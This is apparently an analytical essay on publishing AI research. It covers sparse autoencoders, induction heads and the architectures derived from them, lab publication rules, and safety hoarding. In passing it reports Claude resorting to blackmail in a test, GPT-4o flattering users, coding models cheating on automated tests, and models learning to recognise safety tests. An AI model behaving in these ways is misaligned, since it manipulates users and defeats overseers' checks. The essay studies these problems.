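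Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, though they didn't call the method useless. They wouldn't have changed course because of their own experiment alone, but other teams had also had disappointing results when using sparse autoencoders to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour.

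The results are consistent with some of what Anthropic had reported. Templeton and colleagues had compared features with probes built from only a few examples, and in most cases the features were better for steering the model. Google DeepMind trained its probes on thousands of examples of exactly what they were meant to detect. Features may still be useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

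*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises doubts about the earlier evidence itself. It found that the usual measures of quality were broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text it receives, so a readable feature may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

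Peer review didn't prevent the years of enthusiasm. The Cunningham paper passed review at a leading conference with readability scores among its main evidence. The main thing missing from the early work was a comparison with a strong, simple alternative, and referees hadn't insisted on one. Informal publication probably helped the enthusiasm spread faster, but it also let Google DeepMind announce its change of direction in a post whose contents the team hadn't thought suitable for a paper. That saved other groups from having to find out the same thing.

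### The method and its outlets in 2026

Sparse autoencoders are still in use. Google DeepMind released a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, which appeared in the January 2026 newsletter of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, considers whether the autoencoders recover a model's real features, whether people can interpret those features, and whether the autoencoders are useful.

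Anthropic now uses sparse autoencoders in safety checks. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June, researchers take transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which features were active. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations, many of them about grammar. To reduce the volume, researchers in the company's fellowship programme averaged the activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. A model acting as judge chose the resulting features over those from an ordinary autoencoder as the fuller description of the turn 77% of the time. But the new features were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, succeeding 74% of the time compared with 95% for the ordinary ones.

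Anthropic is also trying methods that don't produce a list of features. In December 2025 it described language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, and in May 2026 it trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language.

The Circuits Updates have become less frequent. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, lists eight in 2024, seven in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The two from 2026 each cover a single topic, and both still include a request that readers treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

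## Induction heads and the H3 architecture: interpretability that helps build models

Anthropic published its work on induction heads in March 2022, hoping that a better understanding of language models would help make them safer. Nine months later, a team mainly from Stanford University drew on it to design H3, a rival to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. The first sparse autoencoder report was meant to get other people to use its method. In the case of induction heads, the people who used the finding were trying to build better models, which gave safety researchers a real example of a capability externality, a gain in what AI systems can do that results from research done for another purpose.

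### How an induction head works

A transformer moves information between tokens through units called attention heads. At each token, a head compares that token with the earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two heads that work together to continue a pattern.

When a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head, in an earlier layer, attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that "cat" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head searches for a token that "cat" preceded, finds "sat", and makes the model more likely to write "sat" next. Strictly speaking, only the second head is the induction head. The pair can do this with any tokens, even random ones. Ordinary attention heads learn to do this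 during standard training, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that a looser form of induction head, which matches similar tokens instead of identical ones, accounts for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text, such as the examples in a prompt, to predict what follows. They studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed during the same short period early in training when in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, they also disabled heads and found that in-context learning got worse. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

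Later evidence supports the claim for small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled every induction head in three language models and gave them artificial sequences to predict. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

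### Two small tests and a new layer

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next:

$$x_i = Ax_{i-1} + Bu_i, \qquad y_i = Cx_i + Du_i,$$

where *u*ᵢ is the input at token *i*, *x*ᵢ is the summary and *y*ᵢ is the output. The work grows almost in proportion to the length, but in 2022 these models were worse than transformers at predicting text.

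To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two tests related to Olsson and colleagues' findings. In the induction head test, a model reads random symbols that include a special mark. When the mark appears again, the model has to produce the symbol that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by a letter such as "a", and has to answer "2". Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the first test and made some mistakes on the second.

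| Model | Induction head test (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models had trouble remembering what came just after a particular event and comparing tokens far apart. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

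$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. In the example, the layer can find the answer in four steps:

1. The shift part delays its input by one token, so the layer still has "a" available when it reads "2".
2. The inner multiplication lets "2" through because "a" came just before it.
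3. The diagonal part stores "2" for the rest of the sequence.
4. When "a" comes up again, the outer multiplication releases "2".

The delay does the same job as the first head of the induction pair, and the outer multiplication does roughly what the second head's search does.

H3 also did well on real text. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on web pages and measured their perplexity (lower is better). H3 scored 21.0, against 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the transformer at 19.6, but so did Gated State Spaces at 19.8. The layer designed around induction heads therefore improved perplexity by 3.0 points in models without attention, but by only 0.2 in models with two attention layers.

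The team then trained larger hybrids. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. With no examples in the prompt, it averaged 56.8% on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 54.6% for GPT-Neo. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. That speed comes from the fixed-size summary, which state space models had before anyone studied induction heads.

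Associative recall wasn't new either. Fu and colleagues took the test from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, and the idea goes back to the 1960s. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to think the test mattered for language, and a worked-out mechanism to imitate.

### From H3 to Qwen

Hyena, the next architecture in the line, kept H3's structure but replaced its main state space layer with a long convolution, which learns how to mix tokens according to how far apart they are. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) describes its test tasks as partly "inspired by mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a model's internal computations step by step. According to its acknowledgements, quoted in the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the work "would not have been possible without" such research, including the induction heads paper.

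In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still predicted text less well than transformers. About 82% of the gap came from 6.4% of the tokens, those that a model could predict by recalling a pair of words from earlier in the text. A transformer with 70 million parameters did this better than a Hyena model twenty times its size. Interpretability research had identified the right ability, but the first test that designers based on it, which H3 had passed, measured that ability badly. It required only one recall per sequence and used few distinct symbols, whereas real text requires many recalls from a large vocabulary. The team therefore proposed a harder version, multi-query associative recall.

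In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) changed the state space model so that what it keeps in its summary and what it forgets depend in part on the current token. They based this change partly on the induction head task. They also simplified H3's layer and replaced its shift with a short convolution. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

A later paper, *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), used interpretability to find out what the short convolution does. The researchers trained small models to recall one of 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. H3's average probability for the right answer never exceeded 2%, while transformers reached 100% and Mamba 90%. The researchers then altered information at particular points inside Mamba and found that the convolution carried each key to a neighbouring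 position, much like the first head of an induction pair. Mamba couldn't learn the task when the convolution covered only the current token, but did far better when the convolution also covered the previous one.

Widely used models now include layers that build on this research. Qwen3.5, a 2026 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which stores associations between keys and values in a table of fixed size. For each new key, it looks up the value already stored and writes only the correction. *ArchSpace* (2026) gives the length of the layer's short convolution as four tokens, Mamba's default. According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three of these layers for every attention layer, and such hybrids are becoming more common. They are attractive because only the attention layers need memory that grows with the text, so Qwen3.5 needs about a quarter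 as much of this memory as it would if every layer used attention.

The Qwen team kept the hybrid design for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares trial models with 25 billion parameters each. The hybrid averaged 53.8% across nine benchmarks, and the version with attention in every layer averaged 49.9%. The team notes that this comparison doesn't show which component caused the improvement.

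Induction heads probably account for only a small part of this success. The Qwen team explains the layer as a form of fast-weight memory, citing a paper from 2021, the year before Olsson and colleagues published. It justifies the short convolution as a way to take in local context and chose the hybrid by comparing benchmark scores. The number of attention layers also seems to come from trial and error. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams independently arrived at one attention layer in every four.

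The easiest contribution to trace is to testing. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), which made the forerunner of Gated DeltaNet practical to train, used multi-query recall as a test. Designers still use it. *MDN* (2026) calls it "highly predictive of language modeling performance", and *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tests new layers on both it and an induction head task. A good, cheap test lets designers discard bad ideas before paying for a large training run. This may have saved a lot of money, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

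### The argument for withholding

H3 alarmed some AI safety researchers, and their reaction on Twitter helped to prompt a long forum post in April 2023 by two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. They asked whether researchers should publish interpretability findings at all. The case for withholding rests on three premises:

1. People who understand how models work can improve them more easily.
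2. Far more people work on capability than on safety, so most of those who use a published finding will use it to make models stronger.
3. Nobody can take a publication back, so an author in doubt should wait.

The first premise is plausible, because a finding can suggest a better design directly, inspire one as with H3, or give engineers tools to find faults faster. The main objection is that model builders have made most of their progress through trial and error and more computing power. In a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a commenter who is evidently Chan wrote that authors had credited interpretability with advances before, but that none of the advances he knew of had lasted as models grew. But a commenter on another post pointed out that trial and error gets more expensive with larger models, so builders may come to rely more on insight.

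The poor record may also mean only that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help anyone. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a method's usefulness for safety and for capability would probably rise together. One researcher they consulted argued that detecting deception reliably might take enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood that much would very likely also know how to build much stronger models. If so, the lack of harm so far is no reassurance about the most important findings. But the two kinds of usefulness needn't rise at the same rate. Builders learn little about making a model more capable from a detector that shows when it is lying, but they may learn a good deal from an explanation of how it remembers a long text.

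The second premise is right about the numbers, but it proves less than its supporters suggest. Suppose a finding saves safety researchers 10% of their remaining work and capability researchers 0.1%. If the capability field is more than a hundred times larger, the finding saves more hours of capability work in total. Yet if the danger is that powerful models will arrive before the safety work is done, the percentages matter more than the hours, and they favour publishing. A workable idea could also help safety researchers a great deal because they have few, whereas capability researchers have many other ways to make progress and may gain little from one more. The premise is strongest for findings like H3's recall tests, which a model designer can use immediately but a safety researcher can't.

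An author can't take back a finding once others have read it. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few findings probably do most of the good and most of the harm, so someone who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. But delaying publication also does harm that the author can't reverse. Other safety researchers lose the months in which they could have used the result, and someone else may publish it anyway. Secrecy does even more harm if interpretability advances through tools rather than single insights. One commenter compared such tools to open-source software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and repair it. He would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models.

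### Closed groups, open fields and the choice of project

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted interpretability researchers to stop publishing their work openly once it could significantly advance AI capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he proposed a cross-organisation network whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to build stronger models. He admitted that this would slow research and said that openly published work on capabilities was a much more urgent problem. He also guessed that interpretability was not yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth.

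Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the induction heads paper, agreed that current work was mostly harmless but argued for more openness. He wanted a large field that included academics, some of whom would inevitably care about capability, and he thought trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse it. He took direct effects seriously, and gave induction heads as an example. His test was whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He also told beginners not to worry, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a real advance.

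Nanda and Soares therefore disagreed less about the findings of 2023 than about what researchers should do when they make better ones. Soares's network would need its members to trust one another's promises, and Szilard's plan to withhold fission results lacked that trust. The network would also need a way to give credit, since researchers earn no priority for results they share privately. Senior researchers with secure jobs can accept that loss more easily than students who need papers to get a secure job.

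Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, doubted that interpretability was the right category to worry about, because any basic research on how neural networks learn carries similar risks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came partly from safety research, had already changed the industry far more than interpretability had. Many methods that make a model easier to understand also make it perform worse, and Casper saw that as an extra reason to publish them. He and Nanda thought that researchers should usually avoid a project if its results would be too risky to publish. This advice is sensible when the risk is visible from the start, but it would hardly have helped with induction heads, which Anthropic's team came across while trying to understand very small transformers.

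### Choosing a channel for one finding

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case through differential publishing, in which researchers choose how widely to circulate a finding by weighing how much it helps safety against how much it helps capability. Detectors and further examples of a known mechanism would usually go out widely. Fundamental insights, which might lead to new architectures, would go first to a few trusted people.

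A researcher might discover that a model confuses two people with similar names in a long document because its representations of the names overlap in the layer that copies earlier information. A simple detector could measure the overlap and warn users that an answer may be wrong, which is useful for safety. But the discovery also suggests how to change the layer to reduce the overlap, which would make the model better at long documents.

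She could start by sending a private note to five or six colleagues, who can check the result and try the change on a small model to see whether it affects capabilities in practice or only in theory. Unless the note leaks, it will give capability researchers almost no help. But it also doesn't give her a public date, so if a competitor is close, waiting many months to publish could lose her priority.

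If the change does little, she has no reason to stop there. A post on a specialist forum would reach most of the people likely to build on the detector, and its date would establish her claim among them. But the audience may not stay small. Nanda's work on how networks suddenly learn arithmetic spread widely among academics after he described it on Twitter.

A preprint would also reach academics who don't read such forums, and it would give her a citable record. People who design architectures would see it too, since they follow the same literature. If the change works well, she might publish the detector at this stage and leave out the new layer. That wouldn't fully hide the idea, because a competent designer who reads that overlapping names cause errors will probably think of reducing the overlap. She would be relying on the delay before someone does, which might be weeks for an obvious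 repair.

A conference paper is reviewed by referees, earns formal credit, and attracts new people to the subject. At a large machine-learning conference, most of these people care more about performance than safety, but by this stage those interested will already know of the result from the preprint. Publicity, such as a press release or a popular thread, is a separate decision. It mainly reaches people who weren't looking for the result, few of whom are specialists who could improve the detector. She could reasonably submit the paper and skip the publicity, if her employer doesn't insist on it.

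This scheme lets an author share her work more widely as she learns more. Its weakness is that she has to predict what strangers will do with the work. Under these rules, induction heads would probably have counted as a fundamental insight, and a private circle might well have kept the finding from Fu and colleagues for a while. It would also have kept it from the many people outside Anthropic who have since studied how models learn from context, including the team that worked out how Mamba performs recall.

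### What attention research adds

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said in 2023 that an architecture of this type was unlikely to become the state of the art. That prediction looks too confident given Qwen's hybrids, and so does the broader claim that no advance inspired by interpretability survives in large models. But withholding the induction heads paper might not have delayed those models by much, because fast-weight memory, associative recall and hybrids chosen by experiment all have other origins.

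Interpretability seems to have a larger effect on capability when it is defined more broadly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts traces H3 and Based to research on induction heads. Based is a related architecture that combines short convolutions with a more efficient form of attention. But Potts gives at least as much weight to less formal analysis. Many researchers have studied why attention heads attend strongly to certain tokens for no obvious reason, and why a few values inside models become extremely large. Potts says this work led to numerous fundamental improvements. Others examined how transformers represent word order, found the early method limiting, and developed replacements that helped make today's very long prompts possible.

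Potts had reason to define his field broadly, because he was defending it against the charge that it had improved nothing, but his examples still support Casper's doubt about the category. Engineers who want better models will study attention whatever safety researchers decide, and they may never call their work interpretability. A publication rule for safety teams would therefore not affect most of it.

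Potts was less impressed by what interpretability had done for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody analyzed the model's internals to find or fix the problem. Anthropic has since used sparse autoencoders in its safety checks, so interpretability now has somewhat more use in safety than when Potts assessed it. The clearest practical use of induction heads is still as a test for people designing new architectures.

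## Google DeepMind's publication rules and what AI labs hold back

Hobbhahn and Chan's scheme lets the author decide how widely to share a finding, but at an AI company her employer usually makes the final decision. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The Financial Times didn't name them, so most of the detail about the rules comes from anonymous sources.

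AI companies used to be much more open. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017 but was late to profit from it, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November.

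### The embargo and the blocked papers

According to a report summarised in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind had started requiring researchers to get several people's approval before publishing, and some papers had to wait six months. The embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons in which Gemini did worse than its competitors. The researchers also said DeepMind had blocked a paper on a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile.

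Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports DeepMind's response that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research. According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the report on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied about the ChatGPT paper that it follows a policy of responsible disclosure, which lets the affected company fix a flaw before the public hears of it. The two accounts could both be true, since a paper can be held until a flaw is fixed and then stay unpublished because a manager wants to avoid a quarrel.

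A six-month embargo can protect a lead by giving Google time to build a new technique into a product before competitors read about it. It makes no sense as a way to suppress a dangerous finding, which may be just as dangerous six months later. The motive for blocking the comparisons is different. Competitors learn no technique from a test that Gemini lost, and nobody can use the result to do harm, but it is embarrassing. Delay helps here too, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the paper appears.

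The embargo can also help Google at the author's expense. Google keeps its lead during the six months, but the author loses priority if another lab publishes the same result in that time. In the protein races Hill and Stein studied, longer delays were associated with larger citation losses. One unnamed researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer".

The best evidence from a named person comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems and left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. A month before the newspaper's report, Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules. He blamed the leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers. He also objected to papers that read like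 press releases or legal documents. He didn't describe particular cases, so his account supports the newspaper's report of stricter vetting but not its claims about the embargo or the blocked ChatGPT paper.

### DeepMind since the report

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said commercial pressure meant companies couldn't share some research "quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). This comes close to confirming a commercial motive for DeepMind's publication rules, but he was talking about the industry in general and didn't mention an embargo.

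In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chairman. That month the data company Zeki published figures on where AI researchers and engineers work. In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve of them for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was only about two to one. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. The current and former staff who spoke to Nolan also gave other reasons, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed. Still, a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the preceding year went to Anthropic, which Carlini had chosen partly because he expected to be able to publish there.

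DeepMind still publishes safety research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 14 outputs from the company, including disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, which Google is unlikely to have released to promote its products. In July 2026, DeepMind's main team working on catastrophic risks published *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, its first general summary in nearly two years. In it, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. This change may lead the team to publish less even if nobody restricts what it can publish.

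The company has also opened the DeepMind Institute, an outlet for writing by its staff and outside researchers about the effects of advanced AI on society. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report* lists economic policy and the transparency of models' reasoning among the institute's first subjects. These essays may improve public debate, but they don't replace technical papers that let others repeat an experiment.

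Some of DeepMind's British staff have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause in autumn 2026. A Google executive told them the company wouldn't enforce it against people who leave. Google removed the lifetime part from contracts for new staff but left existing contracts unchanged. British law overrides such a clause when a worker reveals, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety, but it might not cover a complaint that managers had blocked an unflattering paper. The clause gives people a reason to speak about publication anonymously or not at all, as does OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

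### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons, but that sharing safety research would become more important. In 2023 it also cited competition, omitting GPT-4's size, data and training method from its technical report because of both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety work it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, political bias and self-harm. He said most of this work was unpublished. An OpenAI researcher replied in an online discussion that the company published most of its work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but didn't do much of it. The researcher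 said he had never met resistance to publishing such work. Someone else with experience at OpenAI said they had met resistance on several projects, and the researcher then accepted that he had probably been lucky.

One unnamed former employee, who had worked on policy, said the approval process became more demanding over several years, especially for papers that raised a problem without offering a solution. Another said the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, had mostly been free to publish.

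Anthropic's leaders have made the strongest public statements in favor of publishing. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said on a podcast that the company publishes its safety research. Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads its interpretability work, said it didn't want to hoard safety knowledge. But he also said it weighed each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI progress. This case-by-case policy is weaker than a promise to publish everything.

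Two unnamed senior Anthropic researchers described much the same practice. One said in 2023 that the company would publish safety research even at some commercial cost, though not all of it. The other said in 2025 that researchers were very free to publish but that teams considered whether a paper was worth the effort. In 2024 an outside critic counted only about five safety papers from Anthropic so far that year, which seemed few for such a large safety team. Another outsider had heard that too few people at the company had the knowledge and judgement to clear papers that were probably harmless. This is hearsay, but a shortage of qualified reviewers is a common reason for papers to stall without anyone deciding to suppress them.

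Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff before he joined. He concluded that the company kept secret its methods for training the best models and designing products, but saw safety research as something to publish, because every company needs to be safe and none yet knows how. He admitted that he had received special assurances and didn't know whether others could get them. The accounts of Anthropic are more favourable than those of DeepMind, but they come mainly from people who worked at Anthropic or were about to.

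### What the paper counts show

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. They added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not system cards. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies.

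Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also gave each institution only its share of the authors:

| | Generative AI papers | Safety and reliability papers | Papers on high-risk uses and effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 255 | 67 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 438 | 217 |

About one in six company papers was on safety or reliability, compared with one in eight university papers. DeepMind alone published more safety papers than any of the universities. The companies mostly wrote about testing models and training them to behave as intended.

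The last column covers subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of company papers fall into it. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid research that might expose them to lawsuits or hurt sales. That may be part of the reason, but universities have no products to protect, and only 6% of their papers are on these subjects. Academics also lack the records of real conversations needed to study many of them.

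Public research output fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at DeepMind. The timing fits DeepMind's merger with Google Brain and the stricter publication rules that followed. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. DeepMind's embargo can't explain a decline at universities, so some of the fall may reflect gaps in the database or a change in what people wrote about.

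The method has other weaknesses. The language model sorted papers by title and abstract alone, using a broad definition of safety that included bias, privacy and factual errors. The database had no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added them, but they didn't add papers from Meta's website. They also noticed that their collection lacked OpenAI's main 2022 paper on human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations.

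Even a complete list of a company's published papers wouldn't show what share of its findings it withholds, because nobody outside knows how many findings it has. Suppose a lab produces 100 publishable safety results one year and publishes 50, then produces 60 the next year and publishes 40. It has published a fifth fewer results, which looks like growing secrecy, but the share it publishes has risen from half to two thirds. Hill and Stein could study unpublished protein structures only because scientists had to deposit them in an archive before their papers came out, and AI companies have no such archive. Outsiders would also need to know whether the withheld results were trivial or important.

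Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI, has suggested giving outside auditors enough access to examine a company's safety practices and publish a partly redacted report. Auditors could in principle look at unpublished research too. Shah prefers audits to firm public commitments, which he thinks companies can easily abandon.

### Hoarding and its ordinary explanations

Some critics suspect AI companies of "safety hoarding", or holding back important safety research for commercial advantage. A company might withhold a method so that it can advertise its models as more reliable than anyone else's. If it expected regulators to require a safeguard, it might keep its method secret so that competitors would struggle to comply. It might also withhold results for fear of bad publicity. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, many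 news stories presented this as a fault of Claude in particular, although Anthropic was the company that had looked for and disclosed the problem.

If labs hoarded safety research, several would have to solve the same problem separately, and a lab that hadn't solved it might release a dangerous model in the meantime. There is some precedent in the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that manufacturers kept crash data private partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

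There is good evidence that AI labs leave safety work unpublished, but little direct evidence that they do so to hoard it. Most of it may go unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next problem, and many results are small improvements to a system that only the company uses. The OpenAI researcher who defended the company's record said it rewards people more for putting safeguards into products than for writing papers.

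Some findings are also risky to publish. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers until the company fixed the safeguards. A detailed description of a safety test may end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn to recognise the test. A company can give these reasons sincerely and still apply them more readily to papers that would help its competitors.

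Companies probably have less commercial reason to withhold research on catastrophic risks than research on everyday faults. A bank will pay for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes. It has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of a worldwide disaster, since it would bear only a tiny part of the harm and would face nearly the same risk if it bought from someone else. Accounts from OpenAI suggest that the unpublished work is mostly on practical risks. That fits this reasoning, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the practical work goes straight into products.

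### Human feedback and the limits of the label "safety"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which serves both safety and sales, relies on a separate reward model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score *r*, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

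If the scores are equal, the chance is one half, and it rises as A's score increases relative to the other. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method, with about 900 human judgements, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI's 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed that the method could improve a product. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A competitor who read the paper learned how to make a much smaller model more useful. The method also has a safety problem, because people often prefer an answer that flatters them or sounds convincing to one that is correct.

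Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed a simple way to train on human judgements before they could tackle harder cases, where people need help to judge the answers. He thought critics exaggerated the commercial effect, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. But he warned against counting every improvement in the method as progress on safety.

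Christiano was judging his own work, and writing only about two months after ChatGPT launched. Critics reply that human feedback helped turn language models into profitable chatbots, and that the profits paid for more capability research. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the early papers. If companies would soon have found the method anyway, publishing it did less harm than critics fear, but it also gave safety researchers less of a head start.

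The same difficulty arises with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. One approach is to have a second model point out errors in the first one's answers. This can expose deception and also provide better training data for the next product. If a company learns to stop a coding model from cheating on the automated tests that check its programs, it gets a model that is both more honest and better at programming. It could publish a way to detect the cheating and keep the training method to itself. Other labs could then check whether they had the problem but would still have to work out how to fix it.

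### When most of the reward comes from the product

Heesen's argument for openness depends on early steps earning credit in proportion to their difficulty. AI safety researchers who have applied his model to the race for advanced AI doubt that they do, because a company makes most of its money once it has a finished system to sell. Under Banerjee and colleagues' rule, each of five equally able labs should publish an early step only if it earns at least a fifth as much as the later one, relative to difficulty. A paper brings some prestige, but a company that expects billions from a new model will rarely value that prestige enough to meet the threshold.

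Recruitment gives labs some further reason to publish. Researchers can show a new employer their published work but not what their old lab kept secret, so a lab that restricts publication may have to pay more or lose people. Carlini's departure is an example, though few researchers can bargain as he did. People who leave also take ideas with them, and staff at leading labs have told Albergotti that people move between companies so fast that the research "might as well be published". That may be nearly true for the labs doing the hiring, but it doesn't help university researchers or small safety groups, who mostly learn from papers.

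Strevens's model is more favorable to an agreement between labs to share results. Sharing doesn't change each lab's chance of winning a race if it speeds everyone up by the same factor. Suppose one lab works twice as fast as its only rival, which gives it a two-thirds chance of finishing first. If sharing doubles both speeds, its chance stays the same. If sharing doubles the rival's speed but makes the leader only 25% faster, the leader's chance falls to 56%, which gives it a reason not to share. Most labs probably believe they would teach their rivals more than they would learn from them, so they are unlikely to agree to share everything.

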